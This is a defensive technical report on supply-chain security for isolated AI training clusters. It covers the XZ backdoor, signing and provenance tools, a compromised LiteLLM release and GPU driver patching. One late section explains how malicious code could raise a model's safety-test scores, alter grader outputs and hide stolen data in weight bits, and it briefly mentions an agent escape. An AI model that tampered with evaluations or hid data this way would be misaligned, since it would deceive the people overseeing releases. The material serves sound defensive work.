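Sigstore, a free signing service, would not have helped either. It removes the need for long-lived keys, which thieves can steal. A developer logs in with an existing login, such as a GitHub account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a new key to that account for about ten minutes. The developer signs the file and discards the key. Developers made 46 million signatures this way in the service's first 13 months, according to *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025).

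Sigstore also records each signature in a transparency log, a public list built as a hash tree so that nobody can alter or delete an entry unnoticed. If a thief signs a release with a maintainer's account, the maintainer can spot the unexpected entry. The entry for the backdoored XZ release would have looked normal, because Jia Tan was a real maintainer signing an official release. The log would have been more useful afterwards, when investigators wanted to find everything else Jia Tan had signed.

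A software bill of materials (SBOM) would have listed XZ Utils 5.6.0 correctly, but no vulnerability database had a warning about that version until March 29. After the disclosure, a laboratory could have used its SBOMs to find the affected machines, but only if they included indirect dependencies. OpenSSH, the usual SSH server, does not directly use liblzma, the XZ Utils library. Debian and several other distributions modify OpenSSH to work with systemd, the program that starts a Linux system's services, and systemd's library uses liblzma.

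The 2021 US guidance called only for top-level dependencies. Its replacement, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), was co-written with 17 partner agencies and released on July 29. It calls for every component at any depth and adds ten fields, including a hash for each component, the list maker's signature, and the stage of development at which the list was made. Whoever makes the list must also say whether missing information is unknown or withheld.

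Even a list that met this standard would not have exposed the backdoor. Authors may leave out files that are not code, and the attacker had disguised the malicious code as test data. CISA also says that checking a list for accuracy and completeness is outside the document's scope, although it suggests that recipients use binary analysis tools to look for unlisted components.

### Build provenance and in-toto

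SLSA is an industry specification that grades the evidence of how software was built. At Build Level 1, the package comes with a provenance record, which may be unsigned and is easy to forge. At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so users can detect changes made after the build. At Level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the project's own build scripts, which makes tampering during the build much harder. The record gives the source repository, the exact source version and the build procedure, according to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*.

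XZ's release archives had no such provenance. A rule requiring Level 2 would have rejected version 5.6.0, but also XZ's earlier releases and most other open-source software at the time. A laboratory enforcing it could hardly have assembled a Linux system, and the rejection would have given staff no reason to suspect this release in particular.

If the project had used a hosted build service, Jia Tan would have had to put the trigger in the public repository or change the build procedure to fetch it. Either change would have left public evidence that a reviewer could have found. The provenance would still have been valid, because SLSA does not address producers who deliberately release malicious software.

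Most laboratories would have received XZ already compiled by a Linux distribution. Level 3 provenance from the distribution's build servers would have been accurate, because secure servers had compiled the archive they received. A SLSA build level covers only one build and does not depend on the quality of its inputs.

The in-toto framework can also cover the earlier steps. The project's owner signs a layout that lists the steps, who may carry out each one, and which files each may use and produce. Whoever carries out a step signs the hashes of the files before and after it. The user's software then checks that the files each step produced match the files the next step used.

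For XZ, the layout's steps might have been to tag a version of the source, make the release archive and compile the library. A rule that the archive could contain only files from the tagged source would have caught the altered build-to-host.m4. But XZ's developers normally added dozens of generated files to the archive, so the layout would have needed exceptions for them. An exception that covered build-to-host.m4 by name would have let the malicious version through. And if Jia Tan had signed the layout, it could have permitted anything.

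### Rebuilding from the public source

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same inputs gets an identical file. Whether a reproducibility check would have caught the XZ backdoor depends on the inputs. If a second team had compiled the release archive under the same conditions, it would have got the same library, backdoor included, and the check would have passed. If the team had instead recreated the archive from the public repository, it would have found that build-to-host.m4 did not match.

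However, the mismatch would have been easy to overlook. *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, a Debian developer's audit published on Optimized by Otto, compares the archive and repository for a later, clean release of XZ. Even there, the archive contains a 26,434-line configuration script, an 11,524-line helper script and dozens of other files that the repository lacks. Generated files also vary with the version of the tool that made them, so a comparison has to use the same versions.

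Compiling XZ from the public repository instead of the release archive would have been simpler. Freund found that the trigger was missing from the source archives that GitHub appears to generate automatically. The malicious test files would still have been present, but nothing would have activated them, so the compiled library would have been clean. An attacker who expected this defence could have put the trigger in the repository too, with a greater risk of discovery.

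*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes isolating the phases of a build, which would have worked even then. Compiling XZ doesn't require its test data, so a build system that blocked access to the test files would have kept the malicious code out of the library. A laboratory can get much the same effect by deleting the test files before compiling, and by running the tests on a separate copy. An attacker could still hide code in a file that the compiler does need.

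Rebuilding is difficult to apply to every package. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from four public registries automatically, using only public information. For PyPI packages without provenance, 49.1% of attempts produced a package to compare, and 64.6% of those matched the published one, ignoring harmless differences such as dates. The overall success rate was therefore

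0.491 × 0.646 ≈ 32%.

Most of the investigated mismatches had innocent causes. For example, the developers of one package had used version 3.2.3 of the code generator Cython, while the rebuild used 3.2.6 and produced different code. A failed match is therefore only weak evidence of an attack.

When Solarin and colleagues used recorded provenance to find the right source for PyPI packages, the success rate was only 3.6 percentage points higher than when they guessed the source from other clues. Packages with provenance were much easier to rebuild even when it wasn't used, apparently because their developers had more orderly build practices.

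Python packages with compiled code matched far less often than those written only in Python. This is a problem for AI laboratories because PyTorch contains a lot of compiled code. NVIDIA does not publish the source of cuDNN, so customers cannot rebuild it.

### Review by people and by AI

The Debian developer's audit also concludes that the backdoor was "Not detectable with reasonable effort" by a careful packager. Jia Tan had added the test files without any tests that used them, but careless changes like this are common in honest projects. The altered build file had a suspiciously high serial number, 30, while copies in other Debian packages had numbers such as 3 or 5. Optimized by Otto describes comparing such files by hand as an unreasonable amount of work, but a program could easily flag any standard build file that matches no known copy.

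AI models can also review compiled software. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini summarised the differences between a clean version of liblzma and the backdoored one, then classified the changes as malicious or benign. GPT-5 classified them correctly from either model's summaries. GPT-5 mini did so from GPT-5's summaries, but classified the changes as benign from its own. The test may overstate the models' ability, because the XZ backdoor was already well known and GPT-5 may have recognised it. A laboratory would also need to know how often a model raises false alarms about ordinary updates.

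A laboratory could have noticed the slow logins by comparing SSH login times before and after the update, but only if it started the server as a real machine does. The backdoor stayed inactive under some debugging tools and when the TERM environment variable was set, as it normally is in a terminal window.

### Verifying signatures without the internet

Software can check a Sigstore signature offline if staff bring the evidence in with the file. This evidence comes in a bundle, which *Sentry* (2025) describes as a signed statement together with the certificate or public key needed to verify it. For offline use, the bundle also needs proof of the log entry and its time. A program on the high side then works through these steps:

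1. It computes the file's hash and compares it with the hash in the signed statement.
2. It checks the signature with the public key in the certificate.
3. It confirms that Sigstore issued the certificate.
4. It confirms that the recorded signing time falls within the certificate's ten-minute life.
5. It compares the account or build procedure in the certificate with the one the laboratory expects.

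The program compares the signing time with the certificate's dates, so a file can still be verified years after its certificate expired. To check the certificate and the signing time, the program needs Sigstore's public keys, which the laboratory has to import by a route it trusts. Pulp can copy PyPI's provenance records into a mirror along with the packages. It also supports verification with an organisation's own key, which suits a laboratory that signs packages again in its staging area.

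| Item to carry in | When it goes out of date |
|---|---|
| A bundle for each file | It stays valid as long as the laboratory trusts the keys and accounts behind it |
| Sigstore's public keys | When Sigstore replaces a key; newer signatures then fail until the new key arrives |
| The expected repository and builder for each package | When a project moves or changes its build procedure |
| A list of withdrawn releases, keys and accounts | As soon as someone outside makes another withdrawal |

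Sigstore's certificates expire too quickly to need ordinary revocation. But if someone steals a developer's account, the laboratory has to reject anything that account signed after the theft. With weekly transfers, news of a theft, or of a bad release such as XZ, could take seven days to arrive. An administrator could enter an urgent withdrawal by hand the same day, since it needs only a package name and version.

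### Protection against old and frozen versions

As with the hash lists for bulk data, an attacker can replace a package list with an older one whose signature is still valid. This is called a rollback attack, and it can bring back a version with a known flaw. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps delivering the same list so that the cluster never gets notice of a fix.

The Update Framework (TUF) prevents rollbacks and detects freezes with several signed files. The root file lists the trusted keys, the targets file gives the hash and size of each package, and the snapshot file records which version of the targets file is current. A short-lived timestamp file identifies the newest snapshot. The installer prevents rollbacks by rejecting any file with a lower version number than one it has already accepted. It also rejects expired files, so it detects a freeze once the timestamp file expires.

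Public repositories often use timestamps that last only a day or so, so they would usually expire before a weekly transfer arrived. The laboratory can run its own TUF repository and sign timestamps that last ten days. An attacker could then hide a fix for at most ten days, but installations would also stop if a transfer came more than three days late. The cluster's clocks have to be right, because an attacker who set them back could make an expired list look current. Staff also have to import every intermediate root file, since each new one needs signatures from the keys in the previous one.

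TUF would have accepted XZ 5.6.0 as a normal new release. After the disclosure, it would have helped ensure that the cluster received the corrected package list. The fix was to return to an older version of XZ, which TUF allows because it tracks the versions of its lists, not of the packages. Debian's installer does compare package versions, so Debian named its repaired package 5.6.1+really5.4.5 so that the installer would treat it as an upgrade.

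### An import policy

A laboratory could combine these checks in a policy like this:

1. A signed register gives the expected source repository, builder and signer for every package. Staff reject anything that does not match.
2. If an earlier release had provenance, a new release must have it too.
3. New versions wait 14 days before import, unless they fix an urgent flaw.
4. Two people approve each import, and neither of them may be the person who requested it.
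5. Staff rebuild critical open-source packages from the public repository, with the test files removed. "Critical" includes anything that handles logins or runs with administrator rights.
6. For critical packages without public source, staff require a vendor signature and an SBOM, and compare the new version's behaviour with the old one's.
7. A withdrawal takes effect on the day staff hear of it, and the last good version stays available.
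8. Any exception needs a written reason, two approvals and an expiry date.

The fifth rule would have kept the XZ backdoor out of the compiled library. The waiting period would have been too short, since even a 30-day delay would have ended four days before Freund's announcement. Delays work better against malicious releases published with stolen passwords, because other users often discover them quickly. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 such incidents and found that a strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of 41 malicious releases.

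Santos-Grueiro also tested a version of the second rule in pnpm, an installer for JavaScript packages. The rule blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages. Fourteen of the 16 were blocked because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand, so the policy needs the exceptions in its last rule. The rule also flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of them past it by adding the missing evidence. It would not have applied to XZ, which had no earlier provenance to compare.

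The register should leave out the branch or tag, the label for a particular line of development or release. Certificates often include this label, and it can change with every version. When Santos-Grueiro compared full signing identities, 75.8% of packages with at least two Sigstore-signed releases triggered an alert, largely for this reason. For Python, a lock file in the newer pylock.toml format can form part of the register. As snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains, the format can record attestation data, which makes a release uploaded outside the usual route easier to notice.

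### How many packages and models have this evidence

The use of attestations is growing but still low. PyPI reports that 17% of uploads in 2025 included one. Developers can get attestations through trusted publishing, in which a build service uploads the package with its own temporary identity instead of a maintainer's password. The share of files uploaded this way rose from about 10% in February 2024 to more than 25% in October 2025, according to PyPI (2025).

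The share of packages with provenance is harder to estimate because it depends on which packages researchers count. Solarin and colleagues found attestations for the latest releases of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages in each of four registries, but their count included many packages that few people use. Santos-Grueiro looked at PyPI packages with regular releases and found provenance on at least one release for 40% of them. If that figure held for a research environment with 200 packages, 120 would have no provenance on any release.

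The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has published a specification for signing AI models that covers the hash of every file in a model's folder. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue this way, but users still have to set up the check on download themselves, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). The same paper describes a Kubernetes add-on that can verify a model before a container uses it.

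Some publishers sign only the weights. An attacker can then change the template that formats users' messages for the model, or a configuration file, without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole folder prevents this, but *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers on open model hubs rarely do so.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points to two practical difficulties, the size of the largest models and the need for a new signature after every modification. Size should rarely hinder an import, since one processor core hashing a gigabyte per second can check a one-terabyte model in 17 minutes. Repeated modification is harder to manage, because a laboratory that fine-tunes or compresses an imported model has to sign the result itself and record which original it came from.

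US government policy now puts less pressure on vendors to supply evidence. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), a White House budget office memorandum known as M-26-05, cancelled two earlier memoranda on January 23. The main one, from 2022, had required agencies to obtain attestations from software vendors that they followed secure development practices. Agencies no longer have to use the attestation form, but they may still ask for it and may write a right to SBOMs into their contracts. They must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware.

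Vought argues that the old rules put compliance ahead of real security and neglected insecure hardware. The XZ case gives this criticism some support, because a vendor could have truthfully signed the form while shipping the backdoored library. Unlike a provenance attestation, the form described a company's general practices and did not record how a particular file was built.

The memorandum applies only to federal agencies, and CISA's SBOM guidance creates no new requirements. An AI laboratory therefore has to write its own requirements into its contracts. The requirements could include signed releases, provenance for each build, an SBOM that meets the 2026 guidance, and a deadline for reporting withdrawn versions.

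## The compromised LiteLLM release of October 2026

In October 2026, an attacker got LiteLLM's official release system to publish a malicious version within eleven days of breaking in, whereas Jia Tan spent years gaining the trust needed to release a malicious version of XZ Utils. LiteLLM is an open-source Python tool that lets programs call more than 100 AI services in the same format. Many companies also run it as a gateway, a server that holds the keys to all their AI services and forwards requests to them. Researchers on an isolated cluster can't reach those services from it, but they might use LiteLLM to send requests to models running inside the cluster, or install it unknowingly because another package depends on it.

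### How the official pipeline published it

According to LiteLLM's own investigation, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), the attack began with a key that the company's staff had exposed. On May 27, staff put a configuration file in a public repository that contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. They soon removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

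On October 10, the attacker used that key to enter the agent system and took a GitHub token (a stored login) belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account. The token gave control of all the company's repositories without a second login step. The attacker then used this token to steal the tokens of two engineers.

LiteLLM keeps its source code in one repository and its release scripts in another. The attacker tried to make the release scripts fetch their source from a malicious repository but could not get the change approved, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and then made the change. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the malicious repository belonged to an account called "Berri-AI", which differs only by a hyphen from the real "BerriAI".

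A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, staff had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, though with more risk of somebody noticing.

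LiteLLM had rebuilt this system after an earlier attack in March. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists the changes as separate repositories for testing and release, signed container images, and trusted publishing. They protected the upload credentials, but the October attacker did not need those credentials because LiteLLM's own system uploaded the compromised release.

### One hour and 43 minutes on PyPI

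Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC on October 21. According to 박 (2026), in a post on the Korean PyTorch forum titled *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, researchers at the security company Upwind were the first to report it. LiteLLM's staff learned of the release shortly before 13:00, and by 13:23 nobody could download it from PyPI. The container images stayed on Docker Hub until 14:20, because it was early morning in California and LiteLLM had to wake the people with access.

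The release contained extra files that Python loads whenever it starts, so the malicious code ran with every Python program on the machine, including those that never used LiteLLM. Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), describes how the code stole credentials and loaded more code from outside. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) explains that the code collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and the AI-service keys in the gateway's database, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. A background process also looked every hour for a server from which to download new instructions.

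The cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, including those by mirrors and build systems. Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could reach. By October 26, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

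### What the signatures showed

LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious release, so, as Cornelißen notes, the signature and origin both looked correct. A lock file generated during those two hours would have pinned the malicious version, and one generated during the days of the PyTorch nightly incident could have done the same.

A rule requiring a specific source repository might not have helped either, because most evidence identifies the repository whose script ran the build, and that script can fetch source code from somewhere else. In October, LiteLLM signed its container images with a stored key, which did not identify any repository. In November, it switched to short-lived certificates that identify one. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) shows that users are now supposed to check that this is the release repository, BerriAI/project-releaser.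 The attacker had changed the scripts in that repository, so the malicious images would probably have carried the expected name even under the new system.

The rule would have worked only if the provenance also recorded where the source code came from. A program comparing "Berri-AI" with "BerriAI" would have rejected the release, though a human reviewer might have missed the hyphen. The build service would have had to record the source itself, because the attacker controlled the release scripts and could have made them write "BerriAI".

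Rebuilding the package from the real repository would have left out the malicious files, which were never in the repository. Comparing the release with the repository would have given a less clear result. Singh found that the label for version 1.107.0 pointed to code marked as version 1.108.0. The release's source archive most closely matched a later version of the code, with five files edited. Four of the edits also appear in clean LiteLLM releases, and only the fifth, a single line in the build settings, was malicious.

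Checking for files that run when Python starts would have been easier. Few packages need such files, so staff can review each one by hand. The check would also have flagged one of the malicious March releases, which used the same method.

LiteLLM replaced its signing key on October 23 and published the new key's fingerprint a week later. Staff of an isolated cluster would have had to import the new key and delete the old one, because the malicious release's signature would still verify with the old key.

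### Earlier and later compromises

In the March attack, the thief got LiteLLM's upload credentials through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code. Somebody had compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM's script always installed its newest version, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. The thief uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. FutureSearch (2026), an AI company, found 1.82.8 when a code editor plugin installed it as an indirect dependency. LiteLLM's GitHub page had no matching release, so a rule requiring one would have blocked it.

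LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) says the March releases were available for about 40 minutes. Ofonagoro's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reports that they may still have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. The attackers also tried to suppress FutureSearch's public report. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how bots flooded the report with comments, after which somebody closed it from a maintainer's stolen account. Staff who collect lists of withdrawn releases should therefore not rely only on a project's own pages.

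Malicious releases of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, followed in November 2026.

SolarWinds remains the best-known case of malicious code in an official release. Russian intelligence officers broke into the build system for Orion, the company's network management program, and installed software that swapped in a malicious source file during each build and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds then signed the result as usual. About 18,000 customers received the backdoored updates, starting in March 2020, and the attackers then broke into some of them, including nine US federal agencies. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor that December while investigating a breach of its own network. Orion would also have passed a rule about the source repository, because the build started from the right one. Detecting the change by rebuilding the program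 required the source code, which SolarWinds' customers did not have.

| Compromise | How the malicious version got out | Time until removal or disclosure | Would a 14-day delay have kept it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Stolen upload credentials | About 40 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Official pipeline, fed the attacker's source | 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI | Yes |
| PyTorch nightly builds, 2022 | Public package with the same name as an internal one | About five days | Yes |
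| XZ Utils, 2024 | A maintainer's own release | 34 days | No |
| SolarWinds Orion, 2020 | Altered source during the build | About 260 days | No |

### What an isolated cluster would have experienced

An isolated cluster would probably have missed the October release entirely. Suppose a bad release is available for L hours, and an offline mirror copies new files once every T hours, at a moment unrelated to the release. If L is less than T, the chance that the mirror catches it is

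L ÷ T.

A mirror that copies daily has a 2 ÷ 24, or one in 12, chance of copying a release that is live for two hours. For a mirror that copies weekly, the chance is 2 ÷ 168, or one in 84. The actual release was live for 1 hour 43 minutes, which lowers the chances to about one in 14 for daily copying and one in 98 for weekly copying. The container images were available for longer on Docker Hub, so the chances there were about one in nine for daily copying and one in 66 for weekly copying. A mirror that copied every hour would certainly have copied the release.

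A large mirror faces this risk many times a year. If 100 of its packages each had one bad two-hour release during the year, the chance that weekly copying would catch at least one of them is

1 − (83/84)^100 ≈ 70%.

With daily copying, it would be over 99.9%.

Once inside, the bad release could stay much longer than it did on PyPI. A mirror that did not import PyPI's deletions would offer 1.107.0 as the newest version until a later one arrived, so pip would install it for any researcher who had not specified a version. People would also build it into containers and record it in lock files, and deleting it from the mirror would not remove it from either.

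Pip is a Python program, so using it to install a clean version of LiteLLM on an infected machine would start the malicious code again. LiteLLM therefore advised users to delete the malicious files first, as 박 reports. Rebuilding the machine or container from a clean copy is safer.

The October malware would have done little damage on a truly isolated cluster because it could not have sent out the keys it gathered. Its hourly attempts to reach GitHub, where the attacker kept the address of the server with further instructions, would also have failed. The laboratory could have noticed these attempts, since training machines have no reason to look up GitHub's address. An internal name server that records failed lookups would have shown the same hourly request from every infected machine.

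The staging area would have been in more danger because some of its machines are connected to the internet. If a technician had installed LiteLLM on one of them to test it, the malware could have sent out every password and key on that machine. If these included the key the laboratory uses to sign approved imports, the attacker could have signed malicious packages that the cluster would accept. Staff should keep that key on a separate hardware device and install new packages only on machines with no internet connection and no real credentials.

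### Release delays

Even a one-day release delay would have kept the October version out if the laboratory applied it before downloading, because PyPI removed that version the same day. If the staging area instead downloads each new version immediately and holds it for 14 days, it will still have the malicious copy when the hold ends. The staging area should download only versions that are at least 14 days old, or check that each version is still on PyPI before importing it.

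Several installers can now delay installing new releases. Uv and pip can ignore packages uploaded after a given date, and the JavaScript installers pnpm and npm have a minimum-age setting. These features depend on upload dates from the package index. A mirror inside the cluster may omit those dates or replace them with the date of import, so it is better to enforce the delay in the staging area.

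Most known malicious releases are removed quickly, which is why even a one-day delay worked so well in Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction. But the reconstruction covers only discovered attacks. Undiscovered ones may have been public for years, so the true average time that malicious releases stay public is longer by an unknown amount.

#### Slower security fixes

A delay also holds back security fixes. On October 15, six days before the malicious release, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reported advice that LiteLLM users patch immediately. With a 14-day delay and weekly transfers, a fix published that day could have reached an isolated cluster as late as November 5.

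Attackers can use a published fix to work out the flaw it repairs, and LiteLLM (2026) says that AI agents can now use one to plan an attack immediately. The company is therefore giving some customers early access to its most important fixes through a private registry. A laboratory that used the registry would get those fixes sooner, but it would also run them before many others had looked for problems.

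An unpatched gateway is safer inside an isolated cluster than on the internet because outside attackers can't reach it, but employees and the AI agents running there still can. After the escape through OpenAI's package server, a laboratory that trains agents should not leave known flaws unpatched for weeks.

Most delay policies make an exception for urgent fixes, and an attacker can exploit this by describing a malicious release as an urgent fix. Staff should confirm that somebody other than the publisher has described the flaw being fixed, and then compare the new version with the old. A real fix is often a few dozen lines long. The laboratory can apply just those lines to the version it has and let the rest of the release wait the full 14 days.

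#### Patient attackers

An attacker who expects a 14-day delay can write code that does nothing for the first 15 days. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation. Longer delays would catch a few more such attacks, but a delay long enough to catch the XZ Utils backdoor would leave known flaws unpatched for over a month.

#### If everyone waits

Some developers worry that if everyone waits to install new releases, nobody will find the malicious ones. The LiteLLM cases offer evidence for and against this. In October, security researchers were the first to report the malicious release. Security companies scan new packages as soon as they appear, whether or not anyone else installs them. But in March, an ordinary user discovered the compromise after their software installed the new version within about an hour of its release.

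Suppose that discovery depended entirely on early users and took two hours when everybody installed new versions at once. If 99% of them started waiting and each user was equally likely to notice a problem, discovery would take about 100 times as long. That is about 200 hours, or a little over eight days, which is still within a 14-day delay. An attack that originally took five days to find, such as the one on PyTorch, would take about 500 days.

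Isolated laboratories would make poor testers of new releases, because testers can observe less of what malware does when it cannot connect to its server. Laboratories can still help by running them during the waiting period on disposable machines outside the cluster, with fake credentials and a monitored connection, and by reporting anything suspicious to PyPI.

### What malicious code can do with no way out

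Malware needs an outside connection to steal data, but it can sabotage a system without one. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, destroyed centrifuges at Iran's isolated uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It entered on removable drives, changed the speed of the centrifuges, and showed the operators normal readings, all without an outside connection.

On a training cluster, malicious code that runs with every Python program has the same access as the researchers who start those programs. It could delete saved models, and a laboratory might lose months of work. Storage that lets training jobs add files but not change or delete them limits this damage. Backups on disconnected drives also help, provided staff test them on a machine without the infected package.

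Wrong results would be harder to notice than missing files. The malicious code could change a few training examples, or raise a model's score on a safety test so that the laboratory releases a model it should have held back. A gateway such as LiteLLM is especially useful to an attacker because, if one model grades another's answers through it, malicious code there could change both the answers and the grades. Repeating a sample of important tests on machines with different software would reveal many such changes, unless the code altered results only rarely.

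Malicious code can also remain on the cluster until a connection becomes available. Staff might later link the cluster to another network, or sell a server without erasing it. The October malware would have kept trying to connect every hour, though Cornelißen reports that the GitHub account listing the address of the malware's server no longer exists. More carefully designed malware could include several addresses, or send nothing until it found a working connection.

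Finally, the malicious code or the data it stole could leave in files that the laboratory exports on purpose. If researchers built a container with the malicious version of LiteLLM and later ran it on a connected machine, the credential stealer would run there. The code could also hide stolen data in a model's weights. Changing the last binary digit of each number barely affects the model, and in a model with 100 billion parameters those digits could hold 12.5 gigabytes, far more than all the cluster's passwords. Rounding the weights to fewer digits before export destroys data hidden this way. The laboratory should do the rounding on a separate machine that has never run packages from the cluster's mirror, since the same malicious code could otherwise hide the data again.

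## Patching the NVIDIA Container Toolkit and the rest of the GPU stack

The GPU stack is the firmware, drivers, libraries and container tools that let software use graphics processors. Malicious code in a Python package normally has only the access of the researcher who runs it, but a flaw in the GPU stack can give that code control of the whole machine.

On July 1, 2026, NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in its Container Toolkit, which connects containers to the host machine's GPUs. The flaw affects every version up to 1.19.0. An attacker might use it to run code, gain higher privileges and tamper with data, according to the public vulnerability record reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), which rates its severity 8.5 out of 10. The toolkit checks something, such as where a file path leads, before acting on it. An attacker who changes the path between the check and the action can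 make the toolkit act on a file it never checked.

Version 1.19.1 fixes the flaw. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists no workaround that meets the company's standards, so users have to update. As of November 13, the threat-tracking service OffSeq knew of no attacks that used the flaw.

### The 2025 container escape

A year earlier, Wiz had found a simpler and more serious flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, which scored 9.0 for severity. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains how it worked.

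A container has its own files but uses the host's Linux kernel and, normally, the host's GPU driver. When a container starts, the toolkit runs small programs called hooks on the host to make the GPUs and driver files available inside it. The hooks need administrator rights on the host. One of them also accepted settings from the container image, so whoever built the image could make the hook run their own code on the host. The attacker could then read or change the data and models of every other job on that machine.

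The flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, but versions before 1.17.5 were vulnerable only in one of the toolkit's operating modes. AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists the fixed versions as 1.17.8 of the toolkit and 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters. Wiz lists Operator 25.3.1 as affected, but the vulnerability record at GCVE (2025) lists only versions up to 25.3.0. Administrators can avoid relying on either list by checking which toolkit version each machine runs.

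Wiz reported the flaw on May 17, 2025, at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin. NVIDIA published its security bulletin on July 15, and Wiz published a working attack two days later. Some Linux distributions took longer to release fixes for toolbox, a related container package. Rapid7 dates Red Hat's fix to July 17, AlmaLinux's to August 12 and Rocky Linux's to October 3.

Wiz advises users to ignore internet exposure when deciding which machines to patch first, because the attack arrives inside a container image. An isolated cluster could import a malicious image the same way it imports any other. Scanning for known malware might miss it, since the dangerous part could be an ordinary-looking setting and a small new library.

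A patch can also be incomplete. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes an earlier escape from the toolkit's containers, which NVIDIA patched in version 1.16.2. NVIDIA later found that the patch did not fully fix the vulnerability, and Wiz told users to move to 1.17.4. A laboratory that imported 1.16.2 and then stopped importing vulnerability notices would have thought it was safe.

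### The layers, from the bottom up

The toolkit is one of the easier parts of the stack to update. Its hooks run only when a container starts, so staff can usually replace it without stopping jobs. Updates to lower layers cause more disruption.

| Layer | What it does | What an update usually interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Board and management-controller firmware | Starts the server and lets administrators control it remotely | The whole server, sometimes with a full power-off |
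| GPU firmware | Starts and controls the GPU itself | The whole server |
| Switch software | Connects GPUs to one another within and between servers | Every job that uses those connections |
| Linux kernel and GPU driver | Pass programs' requests to the hardware | All GPU jobs on the server, and often the server |
| CUDA libraries | Run mathematical operations on the GPU | Jobs that use the old container |
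| Container toolkit | Gives containers access to the GPU | New containers, briefly |
| Framework, such as PyTorch | Runs the researchers' training code | Jobs that use the old version |

The management controller is a small separate computer on the server's main board. It runs even when the server is off, and it can restart the machine or replace its operating system. In June 2025, CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a login-bypass flaw in AMI's management-controller software, which many server makers use. Malicious code inside an isolated cluster could exploit such a flaw if it can reach the controllers over the network, so administrators usually keep the controllers on a separate network.

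NVIDIA's September 2026 bulletin covered 114 flaws. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) counts 98 in the GPU display driver, including its kernel layer and firmware, and rates 63 of those as high severity. Servers with no display also use this driver. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026), the worst flaw scored 9.9 and affected the Linux manager for NVIDIA's vGPU software, which shares a GPU among virtual machines.

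Other layers needed fixes at about the same time. *NVIDIA Releases Security Fixes for UFM Enterprise and DGX Spark* (Do Son, 2026) covers August patches for Unified Fabric Manager, which administers the network between servers. Two weeks later, Ubuntu's *USN-8748-1* (2026) announced fixes in 15 parts of the Linux kernel that Ubuntu supplies for NVIDIA systems. A laboratory can ignore some bulletins, such as NVIDIA's November 24 bulletin on embedded computers for robots and similar uses (Security NEXT, *NVIDIA、「Jetson Linux」「IGX OS」の複数脆弱性に対処*, 2026). Staff can tell which bulletins matter only if they have an accurate list of every machine's hardware and software versions.

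### Why one fix can require several updates

The GPU driver has a part inside the Linux kernel and a library that programs call, and both must come from the same release. The toolkit supplies the host's copy of the library to each container, so containers keep working after a driver update. The kernel part must also match the machine's Linux kernel, so a kernel patch can require rebuilding the driver.

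On servers with eight A100 or H100 GPUs linked by NVIDIA's switches, a program called Fabric Manager configures those links. Its version must match the driver's exactly, or the GPUs cannot work together. Newer systems that link whole racks of GPUs also have separate switch software and firmware, which staff should update in combinations NVIDIA has tested.

Each CUDA release requires a minimum driver version, which for CUDA 13 is the 580 series. Newer drivers run programs built for older CUDA versions, so it is usually safer to update the driver first.

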